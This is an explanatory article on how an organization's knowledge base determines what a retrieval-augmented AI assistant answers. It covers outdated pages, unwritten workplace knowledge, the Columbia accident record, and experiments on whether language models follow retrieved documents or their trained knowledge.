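# When an Organization's Knowledge Base Decides What Its AI Treats as True

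## How a company's documents come to determine an AI's answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of getting a language model to answer from a particular collection of documents, called the knowledge base. When someone asks a question, software searches the knowledge base for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. An organization's knowledge base might hold personnel policies, help articles, product manuals and contracts, and the people asking may be staff or customers. What the model could answer from training alone is its trained knowledge. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the pairing of a frozen model with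 outside knowledge that people can update.

Organizations ground their AI's answers in documents mostly because their facts are private and keep changing. No public model has trained on a firm's internal expense limits, and retraining one each time a limit changes would be slow and costly. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons for grounding LinkedIn's support assistant in documents. Organizations also value citations. Each passage the LinkedIn system retrieves carries its web address and source, so a person can check where an answer came from. But if a document is wrong, the answer can easily repeat the error and cite the document as its source.

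In an invented but ordinary case, a retailer gives customers 30 days to return goods. In March it extends the period to 60 days and publishes a new policy page, but it leaves the old one up, and its AI assistant searches both. The numbers come from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026), which uses a policy amended from 30 to 60 days to show what ordinary search misses.

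### From document to answer

Someone first decides what goes into the collection. Microsoft's design guide for RAG has builders ask what content to ignore or exclude. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, accepts public websites, uploaded files, shared document folders and databases. For folders and other sources that require a login, it shows each user only content they have permission to open, so two employees can ask the same question and get different answers.

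Removing documents from the index matters as much as adding them. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that an index covering everything in storage, including old drafts and version history, may return superseded versions alongside current ones. LinkedIn's software limits each search to the latest snapshot of its content, so replaced text drops out of the results without anyone deleting it. This works for a page an editor has replaced, but it would not catch an outdated page that is still live on the website, as in the retailer's case. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that content from a removed file may still appear in search results for a short period.

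Software then cuts each document into passages, or chunks. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens, roughly 600 English words, with each passage repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. Builders can change the size, and the position of the cuts determines which context stays with a sentence. If the retailer's old page has "valid until 28 February" at the top and the return period far below, the passage with the return period may carry no date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship with each passage as metadata (labels stored beside the text), which helps only if a later step uses them.

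Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings toward vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing and 28% against one about eating a moon cake, even though it shares several words with the second sentence and none with the first. At this step the builder chooses the embedding model, which determines what counts as similar.

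To search, the system embeds the question with the same model and fetches the closest passages. OpenAI returns up to ten by default. Amazon's cloud service returns up to five, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at matching exact names and codes, and merge the two rankings. Both companies let builders restrict a search to recent documents, but someone has to set that filter. In newer "agentic" systems, including LinkedIn's, the model determines when to search and how to word the query, but it can still find only what is in the collection. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) calls retrieval the "primary decision-making component" of a RAG system. That seems fair, since a model can hardly report a private rule if it never receives the passage containing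 it.

Some systems rerank the shortlist with a second model that scores each passage against the question more carefully. Builders can also set a minimum score, though this may exclude useful passages. This kind of reranking measures relevance, and both of the retailer's pages are fully relevant to a question about returns.

The software now combines the instructions, passages and question into a prompt. The default prompt in AWS's *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting* tells the model to answer "using only information from the search results" and to state when they contain no exact answer. This restriction is useful because trained knowledge may be old or describe another company's policy, and a person can check an answer confined to the passages. The prompt also tells the model that a user's assertion may be false and should be checked against the search results. This is sensible protection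 against customers who try to talk an assistant into a refund, but in the retailer's case it could also lead the assistant to rely on the old page and correct a customer who rightly says 60 days.

In Copilot Studio, the equivalent choice is a switch labelled "Use general knowledge". With the switch off, the assistant relies on the organization's own sources. In one of the tool's two modes, a builder can also mark a source as official to signal that users can rely on it without verification. Microsoft reserves the mark for sources that go through a strict verification process, but marking a source does not verify it.

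Last, the model writes the answer and the system attaches citations, which also depend on settings. Removing one placeholder from Amazon's prompt template removes the citations from the answer. According to OpenAI's *File search* guide, the answer shows references to files, but the response leaves out the search results unless the developer asks for them. A customer might see a link to "Returns policy" with no sign that two pages have that name.

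### Why the old and new policies score alike

A customer asks, "How long do I have to return an item?" The old passage reads "Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery." The new one is the same except for the number. Scale all the vectors to length 1, so that cosine similarity is simply q · d. Write the old passage's vector as s + a and the new one's as s + b, where s stands for everything the two share and a and b for what the numbers contribute. The gap between their scores is

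q · (s + b) − q · (s + a) = q · (b − a)

The shared part cancels, so the order depends on whether the question favors one number. This question mentions neither, so incidental differences in wording determine the order.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested how often search ranks outdated information first, using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Each question named the person or organization but not the answer. Vector search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, and keyword search for 59%. Most of these facts had about two versions, so choosing at random would have done roughly as well. The test sentences contained no dates, so the search had less information than a well-labelled policy page would provide. In Xu's smaller test, which used made-up company policies, an outdated version ranked first for 35% of questions about the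 current rule, although the search compared words and did not use embeddings.

Similarity is also a poor way for software to detect that a new page contradicts an old one. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared pairs of statements and found that a statement with a changed value had an average similarity of 0.812 to the original, while a rewording of the same fact averaged 0.800. Yadav is promoting a product meant to fix the problem, and there were only 22 contradicting pairs, so the small difference between those averages proves little. The more important result is that the two sets of scores overlap, since changing "30" to "60" is a smaller edit than rewriting the sentence.

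Putting a number in the question may not help a search find the right page much. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keyword search can match an exact figure, but if a customer remembers the old rule and asks "Do I still have 30 days?", the match gives the old page an advantage.

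Often both versions reach the model. In Murshed's test, the top five vector-search results included both a current and an outdated version for 97% of the questions. Unless someone has supplied dates or a rule, the model has no sound basis for choosing between them. Sometimes only the old version reaches the model, for instance when the 30-day rule also appears in an FAQ, a staff handbook and an email template, and these copies fill the available places in the results. Search that takes account of versions can prevent some of these cases. Without it, the assistant may well reply, "You have 30 days from delivery," and link to the returns policy, where the customer finds the same rule on a genuine company page.

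### Faithful answers and correct answers

Faithfulness is how well the documents given to the model support its answer, even if those documents are wrong. Correctness is how well the answer matches the facts. The 30-day reply is wrong but completely faithful, because the old page supports it. If a model saw only that page and answered "60 days", its answer would be unfaithful even though it was correct.

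This difference is easy to overlook in practice, because organizations often measure whether an answer matches its sources and hope that it is also true. Wang and colleagues count a LinkedIn support answer as hallucinated if it contains any factual claim not attributable to the retrieved articles. This is a reasonable way to catch made-up claims, but the retailer's 30-day answer would pass it, as it would pass any faithfulness check that compares an answer only with its sources.

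A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved document and the model's trained knowledge give different answers, or when two documents do. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, illustrate the first kind with a question about who runs Amazon Web Services. The document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, while the model's trained knowledge favors Andy Jassy. Outdated documents often cause the second kind, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists them alongside noise and deliberate misinformation. The retailer's conflict is of this second kind. If the retailer is well known, the model may also have learned the old policy in training, in which case the model and the old page would give the same wrong answer.

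*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) sorts questions into four groups by whether the model can answer from its training and whether the retrieved passages contain the right answer. *ERA* (2026) uses the same groups and assigns a preferred response to each. The table below adapts the idea to documents that are right or wrong.

| | The model alone would be right | The model alone would be wrong or have no answer |
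|---|---|---|
| **The document is right** | Answer and cite the document | Follow the document and cite it |
| **The document is wrong** | Keep the right answer and point out the disagreement | Abstain, or report the doubt and refer the question to a person |

The top right cell is the reason for having a knowledge base. A model's following rate is how often it adopts the document's answer in that cell, and its resistance rate is how often it keeps its own right answer in the bottom left cell. Experimenters can measure both rates because they know the correct answers. A working assistant does not, and in both cells it faces a document that disagrees with its training. If it always follows the document, it will be right in the top right cell but wrong in the bottom left. *When Context Misleads* (2026) therefore rejects treating retrieved text as always authoritative or always suspect, and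 proposes weighing sources by what the user intends. For example, someone who asks what the returns policy was last year wants the old page, so 30 days is the right answer.

The bottom right cell, where neither training nor the passages hold the answer, is harder than it looks. *Divide-Then-Align* recommends abstention here, meaning that the system says it cannot answer from what it has. A model has some chance of doing this when the passages are off the subject. But if the retailer's assistant is given a clear, relevant and outdated policy page, it has no sign that it should abstain unless it can also see a date or the newer page.

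### Three faults of a knowledge base, and one of the model

An outdated document was correct when it was written but no longer applies. Whether a document is outdated depends on its validity period (the dates between which its content applies), not just the date of writing. A page published in March may take effect in May, and a ten-year-old safety rule may still be in force. The newest text is not always the best, and Xu tested this problem by planting recent chat messages with wrong figures among the official policies.

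Missing content is a different fault. If the retailer refuses returns of opened software but only the store managers know it, the assistant may apply the general rule faithfully and mislead the customer. When the collection has nothing on the subject, the result depends heavily on the system. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products with questions whose answers were absent from the knowledge base. Systems broke the rule against answering these between 0 and 98% of the time, depending on the policy they followed. One of the products belonged to the vendor behind the test, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the range is wide enough to show that builders can choose how their systems handle such questions.

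Content is slanted when someone selects or words material to favour a conclusion, and every sentence of it can still be true. Liu and Roth describe a study of 300 news articles in which bias through the choice and arrangement of information was more common than bias through loaded words. A help centre could create the same kind of bias by publishing ten articles on the advantages of store credit and one line about cash refunds. An assistant that drew evenly on whatever it retrieved would then steer customers toward credit. An investigator could rarely tell from a single answer whether the gap was deliberate, and would need to know who chose the articles and what they left out.

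Reading the passages the model received shows whether it invented a claim. If the 30-day rule is in them, the error came from the document collection or the search. If it isn't, the model added it, either from its training or by making it up. A model can also receive the right passage and misuse it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found that in a third of one system's failures in a pilot run, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, but the system abstained or answered wrongly. A stricter instruction to use only the documents can reduce invention, but it does not fix the old returns page and may make the model repeat that page's error more reliably.

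## Studies of organizations: what gets written down and what does not

Someone can find and correct an outdated returns page, but much of what employees know about their work is never written down. Some of it is tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgment that people use without putting it into words, such as hearing that a machine is about to jam. Employees could easily write down other things, but they have no occasion to, or they expect trouble if they do. Researchers studied these gaps long before companies connected language models to their files, and the findings help predict what information an AI assistant will lack.

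### Knowledge that stays in conversation

The best-known field study is Julian Orr's *Talking About Machines* (1996), an ethnography of Xerox's photocopier repair technicians. Orr spent time among the technicians at work and recorded what they did and said. Orr had joined Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, in 1979 to provide technical support, and by 1984 was studying the technicians, according to the magazine Works in Progress.

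Orr found that technicians talked about their machines constantly, even over lunch, and that this talk was part of the repair work. When they could not make sense of the facts about a fault, they told each other "war stories" about similar faults to try out other explanations. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's explanation that colleagues trusted these stories because each came from the experience of a particular person whose competence they knew. The stories also covered customers, since calming or retraining them was often half the job, and individual machines, which had their own histories and recurring problems.

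Brown and Duguid, two of Orr's colleagues at Xerox, drew a general argument from this material before the book appeared. *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991) argued that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals, training programs and job descriptions present it, yet organizations rely on those descriptions when they try to understand and improve the work. Manuals and training materials are also among the first things a company is likely to load into a knowledge base, so an assistant for technicians would have the repair manual but none of the technicians' lunchtime talk.

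The evidence for that "usually" is thinner than the paper's influence suggests. Brown and Duguid refer to several ethnographic studies but examine only one, of a single occupation in one company. As Cox points out, Xerox employed the technicians, the researcher who studied them and the two writers who made the study famous. Ethnography can show in detail how people get work done, but not how often manuals mislead people elsewhere. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the idea some wider support. It draws on interviews at several levels of each organization studied, from partners to consultants in one consulting firm, and concludes that an organization's memory sits in employees' minds and working relationships as well as in its databases and filing cabinets.

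Orr had noticed that audiences who heard about the technicians' stories almost automatically proposed collecting them, "preferably in a data-base". Xerox tried to record some of this knowledge in a database called Eureka, to which technicians submitted fixes for other experts to check. Each entry gave a problem, a cause and a solution. Cox, who compared the published accounts and had no direct access to Xerox, argues that this format left out much of what Orr had seen, including the back-and-forth between colleagues, the handling of customers and the quirks of particular machines. Cox does not deny that Eureka worked or saved Xerox a lot of money. An assistant connected to it could probably have answered questions about common faults well, but it would have helped less with faults nobody had yet explained, which is when technicians turned to stories.

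Recording the conversations might have helped less than one would expect. The stories were already in words, so they were not strictly tacit, but they left out what every technician already knew, and an outsider could barely follow them. A search system would have the same trouble matching an incomplete story to a question.

### Rules that never described the work

A manual can fall short of the work because nobody recorded the details, but an organization might also keep written rules that its staff do not follow. Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a reason for this in *Institutionalized Organizations*, arguing that organizations adopt many of their rules, departments and programs to meet expectations set by laws, professions and public opinion. Meeting those expectations brings legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organization as properly run, and legitimacy brings money and stability,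 whether or not the rules make the work more efficient.

Staff often have trouble applying these rules, because general rules often fit particular cases badly and rules from different outside bodies can conflict. An organization that enforced them all would struggle to function, and one that openly dropped them would lose support. Organizations usually keep the formal rules while employees settle informally what they will do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection then becomes light and ceremonial, because a strict one would only create a public record of the mismatch between rules and practice. People assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

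Imagine that the retailer with the two returns pages also promises to answer every complaint within five working days, because its trade association requires it. The complaints staff know that after Christmas it takes three weeks. The page never described what happens, and no newer version will replace it, so checking dates, which could catch the old returns page, would not catch this one. The model's trained knowledge may not help either. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice, so the five-day promise may closely resemble the public policies of other retailers that the model learned in training.

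Their paper is theoretical. It illustrates its propositions with schools, hospitals and earlier research, but does not test them on new data. They expected more decoupling in schools, research units and government offices than in manufacturers whose customers can inspect the product. If they were right, a hospital's policy collection would be further from daily practice than a factory's parts catalog. An organization connecting an assistant to its policies could easily check for such a gap by asking the people who apply a rule whether they follow it.

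### Why employees keep doubts to themselves

Many employees who know that a document is wrong do not say so. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, set out to explain why. They use the term for the widespread withholding of information about potential problems, which they treat as a property of the whole organization rather than of a few timid individuals. Their model describes conditions that encourage silence and how employees come to share a view of whether speaking up is worthwhile. In *Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern article on the same research, the two main beliefs are that speaking up will bring repercussions and that it will make no difference. As a result, a collection of documents can be more reassuring than the staff would be, even if nobody deliberately slants it.

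The 2000 paper presents a model but no measurements of its own. In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published a study based on interviews with 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, who had been in their jobs for an average of four years, according to a summary in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The NYU article reports that 85% of the working MBA students the researchers interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. It also cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

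The 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The interviewees were few and hardly typical of all workers, and most people with several years in a job could probably recall one such occasion. The figure also doesn't measure the share of known problems that go unreported, which is what someone relying on a knowledge base would want to know. The interviews were about speaking to a boss. Correcting a help page might feel safer, particularly where staff have an easy way to challenge its content, or it might never occur to anyone.

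### How a doubt dropped out of the Columbia record

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. About 81 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs and a meeting transcript to reconstruct what engineers and managers knew during the flight. Because the investigators could read messages that never became part of the official record, the case is unusually good for tracing a doubt through an organization.

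Engineers analyzing the strike wanted military images of the wing in orbit, but on January 22 managers decided not to seek any. Rodney Rocha, a NASA chief engineer, wrote an e-mail calling this decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, later telling investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day the engineers considered adding a slide about the images to their briefing but dropped the idea. They were not entirely silent, because Rocha had e-mailed managers on the morning of January 22 that without better images the analyses would "retain significant uncertainties".

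At 7 a.m. on January 24 the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room, for about 40 minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit. They also had doubts about Crater, the software they had used to predict the damage. Its developers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the engineers put the foam at 1,920, which is 640 times as large. (The investigators later estimated 400 times.)

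This comparison was in the last line of one of the slides, under a title that began "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". A hurried manager could easily have read the slide as good news. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information whose analysis the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced, objected that "conservatism" described the choice of test models, not the likely damage, and suggested that a better title would have called the models irrelevant.

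An hour later McCormack summarized the briefing for the senior managers, without the slides, in about three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris and where it had hit, but he described Crater as the official evaluation tool and left out how far beyond its tested limits the engineers had used it. The chair, Linda Ham, restated the result as no burn-through and therefore no safety issue for the flight. An entry in the engineering log at 8:59 a.m. gave the "bottom line" as no apparent safety-of-flight issue. The official minutes of the managers' meeting, which Ham signed, did not mention the debris strike.

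Reassuring findings also reached more people than worrying ones. Robert Daugherty, a NASA landing-gear engineer, simulated landings with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group but shared the worst only with his managers and a few others. NASA's problem-tracking database similarly masked how common foam strikes were, because staff entered them only if someone had formally declared them anomalies.

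The Columbia case has limits as evidence. The engineers concluded that their analysis, weak as it was, did not show a danger to the flight, and several confirmed this when a manager asked them directly on January 27. The record preserved that conclusion but omitted their reasons for distrusting it. Columbia is also a single case, which investigators examined because it ended in disaster. Summaries presumably often omit doubts that turn out to be groundless, but hardly anyone has reason to reconstruct those.

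### From an unwritten doubt to an AI answer

Suppose NASA had given its staff an AI assistant that searched the minutes and the engineering log. An engineer who joined the mission on January 25 asks whether the debris strike is dangerous. The minutes contain nothing about it, but the log entry closely matches the question. The assistant replies that there appears to be no safety-of-flight issue and cites the log. The answer reports its source accurately, but the engineer can't tell from it that the debris was hundreds of times larger than anything in the software's tests.

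The table breaks the general process into steps and separates what researchers have observed from what one can only infer.

| Step | Observed or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An employee has a doubt, or knows that practice differs from the document | Observed | Orr's fieldwork; Columbia e-mails |
| Nobody files the doubt, or a summary drops it | Observed at NASA; reported by employees elsewhere | Columbia minutes and log; interviews on silence |
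| Search returns the official version | Inferred | Search can return only what the collection holds |
| The model states the official version without the doubt | Inferred | A model that relies on the passages has no source for the doubt |
| Staff stop asking the colleague who knew | Inferred | Plausible, with some evidence against it |

The third step is almost certain when no document in the collection records the doubt. If someone did write it down, the assistant may still lack permission to open the engineers' e-mails, or the slide's last line may be in a different passage from its reassuring title.

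The fourth step is less certain. A model might add its own caution, and it might keep or drop the log's word "appears". But like the retailer's old page, the log seems to supply an answer, so little would prompt the model to abstain.

The last step has the weakest support. Fast answers will presumably replace some questions to colleagues. Yet Orr's technicians also told stories to amuse and teach one another and to show their skill, and a better search tool would not remove those motives. If they did stop talking, the harm could grow over time, because they worked out explanations for new faults in those conversations and would have fewer new explanations to document.

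None of the organizational studies above followed one doubt through all five steps, and all of them predate assistants of this kind. A direct test would count how often employees consult colleagues before and after their organization adopts an assistant. It would also need experienced staff to review the assistant's answers and mark what they would have added.

### Staff without AI also get things wrong

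A fair objection is that staff without an AI assistant also work from partial and outdated knowledge, and the Columbia case supports it well. Ham did consult an experienced colleague, Calvin Schomburg, whom NASA staff regarded as an expert on the shuttle's tiles. He expected a gouge across two or three tiles and nothing worse, and repeated at the January 24 meeting that there was no danger. Many at NASA shared the old belief that foam could not harm the panels on the wing's leading edge. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and did not call the more experienced team in California. An AI assistant should therefore be compared with what staff would otherwise have done, which may include asking a confident colleague who is mistaken.

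A searchable collection can also reveal contradictions that people miss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program had "a wealth of data tucked away in multiple databases" and no convenient way to combine it. One of the main systems required special training to use effectively. The program had also granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Software that can read thousands of records would have been useful.

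It might have helped with the foam as well. On January 22 Lambert Austin, who headed systems integration, e-mailed Ham that the program's reviews had repeatedly concluded they could not rule out a catastrophe from debris. An assistant with access to that e-mail and the log could have shown the two statements side by side. Even if neither settled the question, the engineer who arrived on January 25 would have known to ask about it.

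This benefit requires that someone wrote the disagreement down, that the collection includes it, and that the system shows both sides instead of choosing the more official one. The retailer's two returns pages meet the first two conditions. Rocha's unsent e-mail would not have met them, and neither would the complaints team's knowledge that a "five-day" reply takes three weeks in January, unless the retailer gave its assistant the records of how long replies take.

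## Experiments on whether models follow the document or their training

When a search returns a wrong document, the model may still have learned the right answer in training. To test whether a model follows the document or its training, researchers ask it a question without any documents, record its answer, and then ask again with a passage that contradicts that answer. The model followed the document if its new answer matches the passage and kept to its training if it repeats the old answer, though some answers match neither.

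Suppose a model correctly answers that the United States fought Germany in the First World War. An experimenter then shows it a history passage in which "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" and repeats the question. The answer "Taiwan" would be faithful to the passage but incorrect, while "Germany" would be correct but unfaithful. The experiment works only with facts the model could have learned in training, so researchers mostly use public ones, such as film directors and capital cities. A retailer's internal refund limit would not work, because the model would have no answer from training to compare with the document's.

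### Why early results disagreed

The Taiwan passage is from an early study by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, which used software to swap names, dates and numbers in passages that answered a question. They tested T5, an early Google language model, after training it further to answer from a retrieved passage. A version trained on a general question set gave the answer it had learned in training, despite the passage, up to 20% of the time, while a version trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports the study as finding that models kept the trained answer about 47% of the time. That average does not appear in the text of the 2021 paper, and the wide range is more informative.

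T5's reliance on memorized answers came partly from how it was trained to use passages. The less relevant its training passages were, the more often it ignored passages later. When Longpre and colleagues added examples with swapped answers to the training material, the model almost stopped giving memorized answers. On one set of test questions, the share of memorized answers fell from 27% to 2%, counting only answers that matched either the original answer or the swapped one. So developers can train a model to follow documents, and those who sell models to businesses presumably have good reason to do so.

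Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names had made the passages too odd to change a model's answer. A passage that calls London the capital of the United States but still places the Washington Monument there hardly makes sense. So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting false answers. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace as evidence. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because the model had no firm answer for a passage to contradict.

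When the models saw only fluent passages that contradicted their answers, ChatGPT kept its own answer for 3.7% of questions about people, places and creative works, GPT-4 for 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 for 15.8%. The ChatGPT result is consistent with the figure Jeripity Venkata quotes for this study, that models followed fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time. The same models kept their own answers much more often when Xie and colleagues gave them passages with swapped names, so the switch to newer models can't be the whole explanation. Company documents are usually coherent, so the result with fluent passages is a better indication of how models will treat a knowledge base.

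The models followed passages that contradicted their training less often when they also received passages that agreed with it. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4 gave the answer from its training 65% of the time, and it still did so half the time when two passages contradicted that answer and only one supported it. The order of the passages also mattered. PaLM 2 gave the answer from its training 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last. If the retailer's assistant retrieves both returns pages, and the model happened to learn the 30-day rule in training, that training could make it more likely to follow the old page.

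These experiments mostly gave models false documents. In a workplace, it is probably more common for the document to be right and the model's trained answer to be wrong. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real passages that contained the right answer. The models kept their own wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

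Models that gave up a wrong answer did not always find the right one. Mixtral, one of the models tested, gave the correct answer 77% of the time on average and switched to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time. Models were also more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the passage. For example, a notice that the return period "rises from 30 to 60 days" would contain the outdated answer as well as the new one.

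### When only one source is right

An experiment that uses only false documents gives the best score to a model that always ignores the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) avoided this in *ClashEval* by using both real and altered documents. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a real document that answered it. They then altered copies of these documents, for instance by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.1 and 10. For each model, they separated the cases in which only the document was right from those in which only the model was right.

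| Model | Only the document was right: followed it | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the model was right: adopted the document's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 59% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 33% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 21% | 53% |

The first percentage column shows the following rate, and the second shows the resistance rate. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted about twice as many errors. A model can therefore improve at rejecting wrong documents without becoming worse at using correct ones.

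The models rejected large errors more often than small ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The correct figure was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but not one that gave 300 mg. This is only modest reassurance for an organization, because most errors in a knowledge base are plausible, such as an outdated policy figure that was once correct.

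Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its first answer. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. They used this measure in a simple correction that kept whichever answer the model had given with relatively more confidence. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these conflicts from 62% to 75%, but it also made the model keep its own wrong answers more often.

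Most of the tests supplied one document, while a working assistant usually retrieves several. When the researchers added four related documents, GPT-4o adopted the error 38% of the time, down from 58% in a matching run with one document. But Claude Opus followed correct documents 78% of the time, down from 90%. The extra documents seem to have weakened the influence of correct information as well as incorrect information.

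The news questions most resemble questions about a company's private facts, because the models had mostly not seen the stories in training. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97% with the right one. This large gain helps explain why builders want models that follow documents. The researchers planted far more errors than a normal collection would contain, so their percentages do not estimate how often deployed assistants answer incorrectly.

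### Five newer models and one false sentence

In May 2026 Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, published a test of five models. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick are open models, which anyone can download, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. The test used 450 questions from PopQA, one of the question sets in the 2023 study of fluent passages. The questions were split equally among obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects, judged by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. The study made 9,970 requests to the models, with 8,970 for the main experiments and 1,000 for a test of instructions on 100 questions.

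Each "document" was a single confident sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one sentence named David Nutter as the director of a little-known film that Gus Trikonis directed. In the simplest condition, the model received the sentence and the question, with no instruction about which source to trust.

In another condition, the model first answered the question, and its answer stayed in the conversation as its previous message. The user then wrote that a new source contradicted the answer, and supplied the false sentence. The last column below comes from the test of instructions.

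| Model | Right without a document | Followed a lone false sentence | Followed it after committing to an answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

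Committing to an answer made four of the five models more resistant to the false sentence, especially on well-known subjects. Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed it for 95% of the obscure subjects, but for 72% and 71% of the well-known ones, respectively. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's 95% as its figure for well-known facts.) Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because about a quarter of its answers in this condition took neither side.

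The commitment made a difference only when the models had actually made it. When the prompt just described their earlier statements in a single message, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed the false sentence 94% to 98% of the time.

An assistant that searches a knowledge base is usually in the lone-document condition, because the software retrieves the passages before the model writes anything. The model would not normally show the extra resistance that came with committing to an answer first. A builder could have the model answer before it sees the documents, and some methods for making a model compare its sources start this way.

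These figures look worse than they are. Most of the questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film or what genre it belongs to. In the most obscure third, the subjects' Wikipedia pages had between 27 and 373 views a month. A person who only half remembered who directed an obscure film would also accept a reference book's answer.

Rough arithmetic supports the librarian. Suppose a model is right 52% of the time, as Claude was here, its documents are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the document is right in 45.6% of cases (0.95 × 0.48), and only the model in 2.6% (0.05 × 0.52). When they disagree and one is right, it is the document about 95% of the time. Even if the model were right 90% of the time, the document would be right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. Unless something else suggests the document is wrong, following it is more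 likely to give the right answer.

The prompt also did not tell the model whether to report the truth or what the sentence said. In most reading tests, a question after a passage is meant to be answered from the passage.

Still, ignorance can't explain all of the deference. In the version that told models what they had said earlier, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about equally often whether its original answer had been wrong (98.3% of questions) or right (98.2%). For Claude, the figures were 95% and 93%. Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had got wrong but only 57% of those it had got right. It also rejected some absurd pairings produced by the random selection, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

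### What instructions change

Jeripity Venkata also tested the effect of instructions by giving the models the same false sentences with two different prompts. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document and ignore prior knowledge, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it only 6% to 12% of the time. These three models could evidently resist a false document, but in the simplest condition they deferred to it by default.

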